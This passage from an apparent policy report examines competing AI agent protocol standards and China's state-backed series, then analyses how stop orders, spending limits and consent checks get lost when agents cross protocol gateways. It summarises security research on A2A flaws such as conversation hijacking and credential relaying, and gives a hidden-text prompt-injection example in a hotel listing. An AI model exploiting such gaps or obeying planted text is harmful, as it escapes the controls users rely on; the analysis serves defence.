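In the travel example, DAWN would help an assistant that knows the hotel's name find the hotel's agent and learn which protocol it uses. It would not help the assistant find a good hotel in Kuala Lumpur, because the charter excludes ranking, matching by capability and searching the wider internet. The charter also excludes managing agents' identities and judging whether to trust them. China's series covers identity and matching, so DAWN leaves out much of what the Chinese authorities care about. One engineer in Vienna also raised the problem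 that an agent on a traveller's phone may not have a domain name.

### Agentproto: a conversation with several parties

The second proposal, agentproto, had the widest backing. The request, *Agent Communication Protocols* (Krishnan, 2026), lists sponsors from Alibaba, Huawei, China Mobile and Nokia. Two other sponsors, including Suresh Krishnan, spoke for Cisco in Vienna. The Chinese companies were therefore helping to write an international proposal while their government promoted a national one.

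The sponsors wanted a new layer beneath MCP and A2A. Suppose the traveller tells the assistant to cancel the hotel and keep the flight while it is sending a long file to the hotel's agent. The cancellation has to overtake the file and reach the hotel and any company the hotel has already contacted, without affecting the flight. HTTP, which carries most web traffic, treats each request separately and does not keep track of such a conversation. The new layer would track who was taking part and which messages belonged to which task, whether they were text, sound or video.

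An earlier plan for the IETF group was broader. In January 2026 Raggett told a W3C mailing list that the group was expected to write a protocol for collaboration between agents, starting from A2A. By July the sponsors had excluded MCP and A2A from its scope, and the chairs stressed that the IETF could coordinate with those projects but not direct them.

At the end of the session, the chairs asked for a show of hands on eight questions. The results are recorded in the IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026), a draft that a co-chair compiled from human notes using an AI agent.

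| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the problem understood, solvable and useful to solve? | 124 | 72 | 14 |
| Is the need for interoperability clear? | 155 | 30 | 8 |
| Is the IETF the right place? | 158 | 30 | 14 |
| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
| Are the planned documents correct? | 92 | 58 | 49 |
| Should a group form, with a charter based on this draft? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
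| Would you write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
| Would you implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

People could reject the scope and still want the group if they expected its charter to change. But the 124 who rejected the scope did not all want the same change. Brian Trammell wanted a minimal set of functions. Stephen Farrell suggested dropping the "framework", a document that would describe how all the pieces fit together, and waiting until somebody had shown that agents could pass authorisations along safely. Others wanted additions, such as signals to help applications detect misuse, or a way to revoke an agent's access mid-session. A sponsor from Nokia pointed out afterwards that some people might have taken "correct" to mean "complete".

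The hardest objection for the sponsors to answer was about demand. MCP and A2A already kept track of conversations in their own ways, and Santosh Pallagatti asked why their developers would rebuild them on a new IETF layer. Another participant noted that MCP was about to remove its sessions, which it did five days later. Jonathan Rosenberg, one of the sponsors, replied that MCP's trouble with sessions was evidence that a better design was needed. That may be right, but OSI had plenty of people willing to write documents, so willingness to implement is a better measure of demand. Only 42 people said they would implement the result, and only 110 of the 368 people on the IETF's attendance list answered the question.

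The draft charter gave auditing as a reason for the work. Naveed Ihsanullah argued that an auditor also needs a lasting record of who is responsible for an agent, because sessions end and credentials expire. The sponsors expected other IETF groups to deal with identity, but Ihsanullah doubted that those groups' work covered such a record. Under the Chinese series, registration providers would keep this kind of record.

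A show of hands does not bind the IETF, so the chairs had to confirm the results and reopen the question of scope on a mailing list. DAWN's charter, approved three months later, names agentproto as an example of a group to coordinate with, which suggests that the IETF expected agentproto to go ahead. When the IETF met again in San Francisco from 14 to 20 November, DAWN had its charter, but it is unclear whether agentproto did.

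### DMSC: gateways run by operators

Engineers from China Telecom and Huawei led the third proposal, Dynamic Multi-agent Secured Collaboration (DMSC). Wang's (2026) slides for the Shenzhen conference, *DMSC (Dynamic Multi-agent Secured Collaboration)*, list supporters at Alibaba, ZTE, Tsinghua and several other Chinese institutions. IBM is the only company listed from outside China.

DMSC would put an "AI agent gateway" between agents. Besides translating between protocols, the gateway would register the agents in its area, tell other gateways what those agents can do, and forward requests to them. The traveller's assistant would send its request for a room to a gateway, perhaps one run by the traveller's telephone company, which would pass it to the gateway serving the hotel. The hotel would not have to publish anything, but the gateway operators could see the requests and refuse any that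 broke their policies. Telecoms companies have a commercial interest in running the gateways, and a government that wants to trace agents might also like this arrangement.

DMSC is also the proposal closest to China's national series. The session request, IETF's *Dynamic Multi-agent Secured Collaboration (DMSC)* (2026), names AIP among the open-source projects doing this work, and its reading list includes the design by Liu and colleagues that closely resembles GB/Z 185-2026. DMSC's backers argue that A2A relies mainly on central directories and does not cover coordination between gateways. The first claim is only partly true, since a hotel can publish an A2A card at its own web address. The second is true, but it matters only if agents need gateways.

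The IETF seems to have had the same doubt. It has given the proposal a fair hearing but is a long way from adopting it. In May the backers asked for a session that could lead to a working group, but the session in July was only for discussion. A later version of the request, published by the IETF, opens with the questions of whether such gateways are necessary and where they would add value.

### W3C

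The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, hosts a community group on agent protocols. Such groups are open to anyone, and their reports are not W3C standards. In a white paper, the group proposes a way for agents to identify themselves without a central registrar. For example, a hotel puts a file containing its public key on its website, and its agent's identifier points to that file. When a traveller's assistant first contacts the hotel, it sends its own identifier and a signature. The hotel fetches the file that this identifier points to and checks the signature with the key inside. A phone without a website could use a file hosted by its maker.

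This needs no earlier agreement between the two sides, whereas OAuth, the usual system for granting access, requires a server that both recognise. But the file proves only who controls a domain, so an impostor with a similar domain name could publish an equally valid file. The group also recommends that users be able to keep several identities, so that nobody can link their shopping to their social life. That would make agents harder to trace, which is the opposite of what the Chinese series is meant to do.

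The group's work is close to ANP, which uses the same kind of identifier. Chang (2026), who circulates the group's minutes, wrote in July that the group was settling open issues before finishing its first protocol and use-case documents. ANP's backers are also listed among DMSC's supporters.

*W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026) finds less duplication between the two bodies than one might expect. Another IETF group, for instance, is working on how automated visitors prove their identity to websites, which would help an assistant that has to use the airline's site because the airline has no MCP server.

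### Countries and participants

Flanagan also lists ISO and the standards arm of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) among the bodies working on AI, and one engineer in Vienna urged the agentproto group to build on the ITU's work. Both differ from the IETF mainly in who decides. At ISO, and in its joint work with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), each country's standards body has one vote. China's member is the Standardization Administration, a government agency, while the American member is a private organisation. At the ITU, governments vote, though companies can join and write proposals.

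Voting by country suits a state campaign because a government can ask other governments for support and offer them something in return, and a small country's vote counts as much as a large one's. China's plans to promote its series in Southeast Asia could therefore produce votes at ISO even if few companies there adopted the protocol. Adoption by ISO or the ITU would also help China answer complaints that a compulsory code was a barrier to trade, as it hoped to do with WAPI.

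A state can pay for more engineers to attend the IETF and write drafts. Chinese companies do send many people, and they seem to have influenced DAWN and agentproto. But numbers count for less at the IETF than at ISO. Agentproto won a vote by 154 to 51, just over 75% and enough to meet both thresholds that WAPI faced at ISO, but the vote did not decide the matter. A single director held up DAWN with questions about its wording. The location of IETF meetings may also matter. The United States refused visas to Chinese delegates during the WAPI dispute, and anyone travelling from China to San Francisco in November normally needed a visa, although people could also take part online.

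Approval by the ITU or the IETF does not guarantee that a standard will be used. The ITU approved TD-SCDMA, but hardly any operators outside China used it. IETF standards are voluntary, so Anthropic, Google and Alibaba could all ignore one. If China took its design through the IETF, other engineers would rewrite parts of it, and the Chinese authorities could no longer revise it whenever they liked.

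## Could a state-promoted agent protocol gain adoption at home and abroad?

The Chinese government will probably get its identity codes into wide use at home, because it can make them compulsory and they have no established competitor. It is much less likely to replace MCP and A2A for messages and tool calls, even in China. Few companies abroad are likely to use AIP except when dealing with Chinese partners.

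### The earlier campaigns as a test

The table rates five state-backed standards on seven conditions that seem to have mattered in earlier contests. "Good" means the condition helped the standard while its backers were promoting it, and "poor" means it hurt. The ratings for AIP are as of December 2026.

| Condition | WAPI | TD-SCDMA | GSM | OSI | AIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival's installed base | Poor: Wi-Fi was already common | Mixed: no 3G users in China, many abroad | Good: only small analogue networks | Poor: TCP/IP already linked researchers | Poor for messages and tools, good for identity |
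| Cost of dual support | Poor: few chips at first, cheap later | Poor: few phones at first, cheap later | Hardly relevant: no digital rival to add | Mixed: agencies could run both, at a price | Good: it is only software |
| Openness of the specification | Poor: secret cipher until 2006 | Mixed: public, but with patents | Mixed: public, but with costly patents | Mixed: open committees, paid copies | Mixed: public code, Chinese control of revisions |
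| Control over buyers | Mixed: a sales ban could not make people use it | Good: the state assigned it to China Mobile | Good: operators needed spectrum | Mixed: agencies had to buy it, not use it | Mixed: strong over state bodies, none abroad |
| Working products | Poor: one certified computer maker | Poor: slow network, few phones | Good: late, but ahead of any digital rival | Poor: late and incomplete | Mixed: software and pilots, no results |
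| Trust in the promoter | Poor: voters feared a hidden way in | Mixed: approved abroad, hardly used there | Good: many countries shared control | Good: many countries took part | Mixed: untested abroad |
| Backing from firms that sell abroad | Poor: Huawei and ZTE stayed lukewarm | Mixed: they also sold its rivals | Good: Ericsson, Nokia and others | Mixed: General Motors keen, IBM less so | Mixed: Huawei backs it and uses A2A |

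Adding up the marks would be misleading because the conditions are not equally important. OSI had open committees and the support of many governments, but lost to software that people were already running. The rival's installed base is probably the most important condition, and it is the only one where AIP's mark depends on which part of the Chinese series is being assessed.

For messages and tool calls, AIP looks most like OSI, because the government can tell its own offices to buy it, its products are new, and its rivals are free and already work. Chen, on a personal website about the agent protocol contest, also calls OSI's defeat the most instructive precedent, and presents it as a grassroots standard beating a committee-designed one. That account omits ARPA's order to its contractors to adopt TCP/IP. The order succeeded because ARPA controlled the network, and the Chinese state controls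 several networks of that kind.

### What favours adoption in China

One of these networks is the government itself. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology expects the series to speed up the use of agents in government administration, as well as in manufacturing and business services. In *The Agent's Architecture*, the investor Winston Ma (2026) describes the seven documents as a layer of governance that arrives before a wave of procurement, and names Beijing's Haidian district as the first pilot zone. Ma writes for investors and may overstate the scale of procurement, but the order of events is as he describes.

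Procurement could do more for AIP than it did for OSI. The American OSI rule covered what federal agencies bought, and an agency that complied put little pressure on outsiders to adopt OSI. But if the tax office in Hangzhou let companies' agents file returns only over AIP, every hotel in the city that wanted its agent to file would need AIP, even if all its guests booked over A2A. Network effects begin when companies need a protocol to reach a partner like this.

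The state also has some say over which agents its companies run. OpenClaw, an open-source program for building personal assistants that can operate a computer, became a craze in China in March. State-owned enterprises are not allowed to use it, according to *China's platform economy is an AI deployment engine*, an article from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. City governments, however, gave OpenClaw ventures cash and free computing. Similar grants could easily cover the modest cost of adding AIP to a software product.

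A compulsory identity code is the government's strongest instrument, and it plans to make the identity code standards compulsory first. Some sectors will face closer control regardless. AppSec Adventures (2026), a blog that reposted an analysis of the May policy on agents, reports stricter filing, testing and certification for finance, healthcare, government and the courts. Registering an agent for a code would add little work for a hospital that already has to file and test it.

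The third advantage is that a few companies run most of the services a Chinese agent would need to reach. Tencent and Alibaba can each offer payments, messaging and shopping in-house. A handful of film studios held a similar position in the contest between Blu-ray and HD DVD, which ended within weeks of one studio choosing a side. If WeChat accepted outside agents only over AIP, developers across China would add support for it within months.

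According to CFR, China's industry ministry ran a campaign in 2021 against the "walled gardens" of Tencent and Alibaba, and Chinese regulators have forced rivals to make their products work together in social media and smart home devices. CFR suggests that regulators could eventually do the same for agents.

Finally, few assistants in China come from American AI companies. Winston Ma says that OpenAI and Anthropic refuse to sell there, although Microsoft sells OpenAI's models to ByteDance. A hotel in Hangzhou with mostly Chinese guests therefore has little need to stay compatible with foreign assistants. It could drop A2A once all its partners supported AIP, but some of its Chinese partners currently use A2A.

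### What stands in the way

Large Chinese companies, including Alibaba, already use MCP and A2A. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced in October that Alibaba had donated OpenSandbox, a project for running agents safely, which suggests that the company expects to stay involved with the foundation. The foundation also scheduled a conference in China for September, according to the Linux Foundation.

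Exports give these firms a second reason to stay. Chinese models cost a fifth to a twentieth as much as American ones, according to estimates that CFR cites, and in early April the six most used models worldwide were all Chinese. That ranking probably covers OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, and leaves out much of the use that goes directly through the American companies. Even so, many developers outside China now build on Chinese models.

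This does very little for AIP. A developer in Jakarta who swaps an American model for a Chinese one can keep every MCP server the application already uses, because the application handles the protocol and the model only has to choose a tool. Chinese firms win that customer by working with the customer's existing tools. CFR argues more generally that China's lead in deploying AI doesn't automatically bring the power to set global standards.

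The largest obstacle at home may be the platforms. Guangming Daily quotes Mao Wei, who directs a state engineering centre for the domain name system, as saying that many companies run their internal agents on private protocols that cannot connect to anything outside. Mao says this leaves users stuck in separate "information chimneys" with no choice. A national standard gives platforms a common format, but it doesn't oblige them to respond to each other's agents.

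Large platforms have good reasons not to open their services to competitors' agents. Meituan decides which restaurants its users see first, and it would lose some of that influence if Alibaba's assistant could choose a restaurant and order through Meituan. Meituan has joined the AIP pilots, but it could take part fully and still open only functions it loses nothing by sharing. Katz and Shapiro's model predicts this reluctance from firms with large networks. The 2021 campaign is evidence that the state can overcome it, but also that publishing a standard was not enough on its own.

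Government institutions have not settled on one scheme either. Guangming Daily describes an "agent domain name system", launched by Chinese engineers, that gives an agent an identity, a statement of which services it may offer, and a location where others can find it. These functions largely overlap with the codes, descriptions and discovery service in GB/Z 185-2026. A Chinese company therefore has several official or half-official ways to identify an agent, including the rival handshake protocol and Alibaba Cloud's registration by domain name.

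Each month of voluntary pilots also adds to the number of agents that somebody would later have to register. CFR reports that China had 85,000 active copies of OpenClaw in mid-March, against 48,900 in the United States. The Chinese copies all started running without an identity code, and they outnumber the codes that providers had issued by late July by more than forty to one.

### Where the comparison fails

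The earlier standards mostly covered equipment, while agent protocols are software. China Mobile had to replace 3G equipment that its suppliers could not upgrade. A phone maker can add AIP to a hundred million phones in one update and remove it in the next. Support for AIP could therefore grow much faster than support for TD-SCDMA did, but it would be much weaker evidence of lasting adoption.

Frequent changes also weaken the incumbent protocols a little. A writer for the Agentic AI Foundation called MCP's July version a break with the earlier standard, especially for large deployments. A company that has to rewrite its servers anyway could switch to AIP at the same time, whereas an operator with thousands of base stations gets such a chance perhaps once in ten years. But most companies have no reason to switch, because the new MCP still connects them to all their old partners and free software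 kits do much of the rewriting.

A national standard has to keep up with this pace. SESEC reports that the Chinese regulator is shortening the whole process and will issue guidance documents first in fast-moving fields, so that industry can agree quickly. This removes one of the weaknesses of OSI, whose committees took years. It also complicates the mandate, because a government that makes a standard compulsory has to stop changing it for a while. It is easier to keep an identity code unchanged for a decade than a message format.

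Governments also control no scarce resource that agent protocols need, whereas they controlled the spectrum that GSM operators needed. China can block foreign websites, and Wilcox sees the same logic in its plans for an agent protocol. But a hotel and an assistant in Hangzhou can run A2A with copies of the software they already have, without any foreign service that China could block at the border. The state would have to act on the companies instead, through licences, inspections or the platforms.

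The biggest difference is that agents may be able to translate between protocols themselves. In the past, engineers had to build a gateway for each pair of standards, but an AI agent can read documentation and write software. If the traveller's assistant supports only A2A and the hotel in Kuala Lumpur supports only AIP, the assistant could fetch the AIP specification, identify the fields for the dates and price limit, write a small program to convert its request, and test it with a harmless question about the swimming pool. It could then save the program for the next hotel.

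Companies are also building ready-made translators between protocols. BestHub's *Why 2026 Is the Year of AI Agent Explosion* reports that China Mobile's research institute has released an open-source gateway connecting MCP, A2A, ANP and IBM's former protocol. BestHub is an aggregator, and the report gives no test results. If the report is right, China Mobile, a state-owned operator, has responded to the variety of protocols by connecting them, as it did when phones began to support several 3G and 4G standards.

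### What cheap translation does to a newcomer

The example of the hotel group choosing a protocol shows why translation can both help and hurt AIP. The incumbent reaches 80% of the group's partners and the newcomer 20%, and reaching all of them is worth 10 a year. A gateway preserves a fraction q of the value of a direct connection. This time, suppose each protocol has a stand-alone value of 2.

The newcomer is then worth 2 + 2 + 8q to the group, and the incumbent 2 + 8 + 2q. The incumbent's lead is the difference between them:

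(10 + 2q) − (4 + 8q) = 6 − 6q

Without a gateway the lead is 6. With a gateway that preserves 90% of the value it is 0.6, and with a perfect one it is zero. So with such a gateway, a hotel group that picks the newcomer for some other reason, such as a subsidy or a government contract, gives up very little. A modest incentive would then be enough for AIP to win over a group that is choosing for the first time.

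But a gateway never makes the lead negative, so a group that already uses the incumbent gains nothing by moving unless the newcomer is better. If the newcomer has a stand-alone worth of 4, as in the original example, a perfect gateway lets the group gain 2 by moving, but a switching cost of 2 cancels that gain. The market then stops tipping in either direction, and both protocols survive with the users they already have.

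In China, AIP will probably coexist with MCP and A2A for years. State bodies, state-owned factories and companies that depend on them could use it without cutting themselves off from everyone else, who could carry on as before. The government would have reduced the isolation between platforms through translation between protocols, but it would not have replaced the protocols it says fall short.

### Why identity is different

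A gateway can convert an A2A request into an AIP request because both contain roughly the same information, but it can't produce a valid identity code for an agent that nobody has registered. The gateway could present its own code, but then the hotel could identify only the gateway, not the agent using it.

A company can also keep A2A for its bookings and list the code among the security checks on its agent card. This makes it much easier for a government to get its standard adopted at the identity layer, because no one has to give up software that works.

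The identity layer has no incumbent, but that may not last, since W3C (2024) includes an identity framework among the tasks of its community group on agent protocols. The Chinese series is ahead because it has a complete scheme and an operator, but its 2,000 codes are too few to count as an installed base. If the regulator waits three or four years to make codes compulsory, Chinese companies might by then have a working international system to defend, as they had with Wi-Fi in 2003.

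The technical case for a register is stronger than the case for WAPI was. In 2003, 802.11i was already in development, whereas the main Western agent projects have not settled who should vouch for an agent. Whether companies outside China want China's register depends mostly on who issues the codes.

### ASEAN and other markets

In July, Yicai reported a Chinese plan to promote the series in ASEAN, but no ASEAN government appears to have endorsed it publicly. Forkast points out that the cooperation initiative built on the series is not binding, so its influence depends on how many partners choose the standards.

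A hotel in Kuala Lumpur would have some reason to add AIP. Suppose 15% of its partners are Chinese assistants that accept only AIP, and A2A reaches the rest. Adding AIP would be worth 1.5 a year on the earlier scale, so the hotel would do it if supporting both protocols cost less than that. Shops outside China made a similar calculation when they began accepting Alipay from Chinese tourists while continuing to take Visa.

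The hotel may have even less reason than this to support AIP directly. A booking site that translates between the protocols and preserves 90% of the value would already bring in 1.35 of the 1.5, so supporting AIP directly would add only 0.15. Small hotels rarely deal with foreign technology when an intermediary will do it for them. AIP could then carry bookings to Malaysia without any Malaysian company having chosen it.

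Codes are harder to spread abroad. A Malaysian hotel might register with a Chinese provider to receive Chinese guests, even though the provider could cut it off from them. But it would have no reason to demand Chinese codes from a guest's assistant in Singapore. China has a better chance of seeing Malaysia copy the format for its own register. The university design that resembles the national series has a field for the registration centre, so in principle each country could run its own. China's SM4 cipher spread in a similar way.

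Financing could push some countries further toward adoption, since Chinese firms building a port or a railway might also supply the agents that run it. But Sheehan and Feldgoise found few documented cases of Chinese companies locking other countries into Chinese standards, apart from some overseas railways. China has signed many memorandums with partner countries on recognising each other's standards, but Chinese standards experts told Sheehan and Feldgoise that these agreements have "no substance".

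International approval is a separate and easier aim. SESEC thinks China will very likely develop its agent protocols at home and then propose them to ISO, the IEC and the ITU. The ITU has already approved a recommendation on evaluating AI agents, and according to DigiChina's *Lexicon*, Chinese state media credited a Chinese state institute with leading the work. Sheehan and Feldgoise warn that China can push a domestic standard through the ITU and then require it at home as an international one. Success at the ITU might help AIP mainly by giving it a firmer mandate in China, and much less by attracting foreign users.

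### Do analysts expect too much?

Several analysts expect Chinese influence over agent standards to grow. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, reads the May policy as a sign that China wants to avoid depending entirely on foreign technology for its next generation of AI infrastructure and to help shape global protocols. Forkast goes further and imagines China building the infrastructure of the whole agent economy while the United States and Europe focus on other questions. Geopolitechs's reading follows closely from the policy's contents. Forkast's scenario depends on foreign companies finding the series useful, and Forkast overlooks how much work American companies have already done on the same questions.

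Sheehan and Feldgoise argue that such fears are overblown. Their evidence includes fifteen submissions from American industry bodies to NIST, of which only one described undue Chinese influence in standards bodies and two more mentioned the concern. They admit that companies may have kept quiet for fear of trouble in China. The article dates from 2023, before any of these protocols existed, and is mainly about standards committees. But its central argument, that industry will ignore a voluntary standard it doesn't find useful, applies even more strongly to software that anyone can download for free.

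Li Xing of Tsinghua University, who thinks voluntary adoption decides such contests, comes closest to combining the two views. Li also told Guangming Daily that the contest over agent protocols is still in a trial-and-error stage and that a standard should be open, easy to extend and easy to move to. Li hoped for eventual "relative" unity, which seems to mean something short of a single winner.

The argument that a standard needs willing users is hard to fault for foreign markets, and it fits the spread of GSM and TCP/IP wherever nobody could mandate them. At home it is only half right. More than 190 million people used TD-SCDMA because their operator, China Mobile, had no choice, and hardly any of them would have known what it was. The state can do without willing users if it controls the company that serves them. For agents, those companies are the platforms, which are stronger and less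 obedient than China Mobile, but the regulator has made them open up before.

China could also gain influence without AIP winning. The authorities could keep their own rules for identity but revise Parts 6 and 7 to match A2A and MCP, much as China Mobile gave up TD-SCDMA's timing for 4G. Chinese firms in the Agentic AI Foundation could meanwhile press for the codes to fit into A2A cards. Many Chinese companies would probably prefer this, since it would let them sell one product everywhere.

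### Forecasts by layer and market

The percentages below are rough judgements for the end of 2029, and a well-informed reader could differ by ten points or more on most of them. The test for each requires more than publishing a document.

| Layer and market | Test | Chance | What would change the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity codes in China | The law requires codes in at least one large sector, and major platforms check them | 75% | Up: a draft mandatory standard with a date. Down: no draft by the end of 2027 |
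| AIP messages and tool calls in China, as an option | Most of the largest platforms accept outside agents over AIP | 45% | Up: a new campaign against walled gardens. Down: pilots that end without published results |
| AIP messages and tool calls in China, as the main system | AIP carries more traffic between companies than A2A and MCP do | 15% | Up: a big platform that accepts only AIP. Down: more Chinese phones and apps connecting over A2A |
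| Identity codes in ASEAN | Local companies use the Chinese format when no Chinese partner is involved | 10% | Up: a national register in an ASEAN country that copies the format. Down: an agreed IETF or W3C system |
| AIP messages and tool calls in ASEAN | The same | 5% | Up: local software firms that add AIP without a subsidy. Down: booking and payment companies that translate for them |
| Either layer in the United States, the EU or Japan | The same | 2% | Up: a large Western cloud company that offers AIP to its customers at home |

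There is perhaps a 60% chance that ISO, the IEC or the ITU will have published a standard that draws heavily on the Chinese series by then. Such a standard would probably get more attention than it deserves, since ITU approval did so little to spread TD-SCDMA abroad.

The estimates for messages in China depend heavily on Tencent. WeChat is connecting to phone assistants over A2A, and other companies will follow it because they need its users. If Tencent moved those connections to AIP, whether by choice or on instructions, the 15% estimate would be far too low.

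## What happens to safety controls when agents use different protocols?

People control agents partly through the messages agents exchange, which can show who is asking, how much an agent may spend and when it has to stop. When a request crosses from one protocol to another, a gateway has to translate these controls, and some have no exact counterpart on the other side. Identity and stop orders are especially at risk because the gateway takes the place of the original sender. A single protocol would not solve the problem, since A2A loses some of the same information even between A2A agents. A flaw in a universal protocol would also affect everyone. Most of the evidence comes from studying specifications, and nobody appears to have measured how often working gateways drop a safety control.

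### The controls in a message

Suppose a traveller in London wants two nights at a hotel in Hangzhou for no more than $300. The traveller's assistant uses A2A, while the hotel's agent follows the Chinese series. A booking company runs a gateway between them.

Several controls could be sent with the request. Identity shows which agent is asking and on whose behalf. A permission limit, here $300, restricts what the agent may agree to. A stop order ends one task, while a revocation order withdraws an agent's right to act at all. The origin of an instruction matters because the traveller is allowed to give the assistant orders but the hotel's web page is not. An agent may also need to warn the next one, for instance that the hotel's listing contains hidden text telling agents to book the suite.

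A control such as a spending limit is much more useful as a separate field than as a sentence. If the limit has its own field, ordinary software can reject a $310 bill that exceeds it. If the limit appears only in the text of the request, a language model has to notice and follow it. A gateway can therefore copy the sentence exactly from one protocol to another and still lose the protection. Safety interoperability means that such controls work across different systems, which is a stricter test than whether the booking goes through.

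### The booking crosses a gateway

The assistant first logs in to the gateway. The gateway then opens a second task with the hotel under its own identity code, so the hotel's agent sees a request from the booking company. Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026) explain in *A2ABreak* that A2A ties identity to the connection instead of the message, so each agent knows only the agent directly before it.

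The Chinese column below draws on the design by Liu and colleagues and on a related draft led by an engineer at China Telecom, *Multi-agent Collaboration Protocol Suite* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which was submitted to the IETF. Neither is the national series itself.

| Control | What A2A carries | Nearest Chinese counterpart | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | A login between neighbours and an optional signed card | Identity code and credential | The gateway's code replaces the assistant's identity |
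| Spending limit | A field in a payment extension, or plain text | A credential that can show authorisation | Survives only if both sides support a payment format |
| Stop order | CancelTask | Task management between the two agents | Survives if the gateway links its two tasks |
| Revocation | Each partner refuses the agent | A published list of revoked credentials | Action against the assistant does not reach the hotel |
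| Origin of instructions | The sender's role in the conversation | The code of the agent that opened the task | The traveller disappears from the record |
| Warnings | Text | Text and monitoring logs | The words survive, but nothing acts on them automatically |

The spending limit is the easiest control to lose unnoticed, because the booking still succeeds without it. A2A needs the Agent Payments Protocol to express the limit, and China's national standards do not yet cover transactions. The gateway's credential might help, but it shows only what the booking company may do in general, which could include reserving a suite over the limit.

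In the opposite direction, an A2A hotel can protect itself by making the payment extension compulsory. The official A2A software kit for the Go programming language, documented on pkg.go.dev, has a specific error for callers that do not declare support for a required extension. A gateway that ignored spending limits would then get an error and could not book a room. This protection fails if the gateway declares support but still fills in the wrong amount.

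Sometimes the original message lacks the information a gateway is supposed to translate. *InterSAGE* (2026), which proposes its own protocol, notes that A2A does not yet have a standard way to record a chain of agents acting for one another. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), MCP does not readily handle authority that passes from a person to one agent and then to another, even after the July revision. If the assistant's message never identified the traveller, even a perfect translation would not tell the hotel who the traveller is.

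A2A's task states can show that an agent has refused a task or needs more input, but none means "continue with caution". A gateway that receives a warning from the Chinese side must either put it in the text, where the assistant's model may not take it into account, or stop the task, which may be unnecessary.

### Who can cancel the booking

The gateway created two tasks, each with its own number. Lotfi and colleagues explain that A2A ties each task to the client that created it, so the assistant can cancel only its own task with the gateway. On the Chinese side, a May 2026 draft on the IETF (2026) site describes one Leader Agent that issues the task and Partner Agents that carry it out. Here the gateway is the Leader, and the hotel's agent, which has never dealt with the assistant, would have no reason to follow its instructions.

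When the traveller cancels, the assistant sends CancelTask to the gateway. The gateway looks up the matching task at the hotel, sends the hotel a stop order, waits for confirmation and reports back. If the gateway has restarted and lost the link between the two task numbers, it cannot pass on the order. It is worse if the gateway reports "canceled" before the hotel has agreed, because the traveller then books a second hotel and pays for both.

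Even without a gateway, CancelTask guarantees fairly little. Google Cloud's developer reference, *Package a2a.v1*, says that after a cancellation the client should expect no more updates on the task, "if supported". The hotel's agent could still be working after the updates end. Lotfi and colleagues also found no time limit on tasks that pause to wait for an answer. If the hotel asks whether the traveller wants twin beds and the question gets lost at the gateway, the task could stay open indefinitely.

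The gateway's operator can also cancel the hotel booking without asking the traveller, a power nobody meant to give it. If the operator goes out of business or loses its own identity code, travellers who booked through it can no longer cancel by agent. They could still telephone the hotel, but a phone call would not help much if the agent were trading shares or operating machinery.

### How small losses add up

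The number of translators depends on how gateways are designed. For example, connecting five protocols directly takes ten two-way translators, one for each pair. *Agentic Communication Networks* (2026) proposes a gateway that first converts every message into a shared format, so each protocol needs only one translator to and from that format, or five in total. Ten protocols would need 45 translators if connected directly and ten with the shared format.

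The shared format requires two conversions per message instead of one, and it can carry only the controls its designers thought of. *Agentic Communication Networks* recommends that a gateway preserve each agent's authority and the context of its task, and that urgent actions follow a path whose timing engineers can verify. A stop order is an obvious candidate for such a path.

As a second illustration, suppose a stop order passes along a chain of agents, and each crossing between protocols preserves it 95% of the time, with independent losses. The order would reach the last agent about 90% of the time after two crossings and about 77% of the time (0.95⁵) after five. The 95% figure is invented, and few hotel bookings would involve five crossings, but a factory buying parts through several suppliers' agents might.

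The reason for the losses matters more than the exact rate. If messages get lost at random, the sender can resend once when it gets no confirmation, which raises the success rate to 99.75% for each crossing and about 99% for all five. But a gateway that has no field for stop orders will drop the second attempt too. *AI Agent Communication from Internet Architecture Perspective* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists lost messages and inconsistent records among the problems of fragmented agent systems, but it does not separate random losses from those caused by a missing field, which need a different remedy.

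### What security researchers have found

Lotfi and colleagues studied the A2A specification alone. They used language models to turn version 1.0 into 929 formal statements, and then into a map of 37 states and the 76 steps between them. The system searched the map for attacks by an agent that obeys every rule, against partners that have switched on every optional protection. It proposed 17 attacks, and its own checks rejected one. Three of the researchers reviewed the remaining 16, discarded a duplicate and four false alarms, and confirmed 11.

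One confirmed flaw is that A2A gives each continuing conversation a number, but its specification does not define who owns that number. If another customer of the Hangzhou hotel learned the traveller's number, that customer's agent could open a task in the same conversation and get answers based on what the traveller had said. In another attack, a dishonest agent in the middle of a chain passes back a request for credentials, and the traveller cannot tell which agent asked for them. A third flaw is that agents describe their own skills. A signature on the hotel's agent card proves who published the card, but not that the hotel can do what it advertises.

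These flaws are in A2A's design, so building it correctly does not remove them, though an operator can add protections that the specification doesn't require. The researchers did not document any actual theft or break into any company's agents. They have reported the two flaws they consider most serious to A2A's maintainers, who are working with them on repairs.

*AgentRFC* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026), most relevant here for its work on gateways, tested MCP, A2A and three other protocols against eleven security principles. The researchers built small mathematical models of the protocols and had a computer search every possible sequence of events in them for violations. It found violations in 33 of the 55 combinations of protocol and principle. Some of these involve principles the protocol never promised to meet, so the total partly reflects what the researchers would like the protocols to have.

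They then modelled five ways of joining protocols through a shared bridge, and 20 of the 21 safety properties they checked failed. None of these failures would appear in a study of one protocol alone. In one failure, the first protocol requires the user's consent to a sensitive action, but the bridge can route the action through a second protocol that doesn't. In the travel example, the traveller would never see a request to approve the payment. Neither protocol's record-keeping covered the bridges.

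The pattern that Zheng and Zhang rate as most dangerous is a chain of tool servers, in which one server passes calls to another behind it. All five properties they checked there failed, even though the chain involves no rival protocols. This suggests that much of the danger comes from passing requests through intermediaries, whether or not they translate anything.

The models contained two or three agents. They show that the rules allow a failure, but not how often it happens. The study dates from March 2026, before MCP's July revision, and the researchers were still checking their findings on real software. Even so, a failure in a small model is a failure of the rules as the researchers wrote them down, and it's hard to see why a larger system would be safer.

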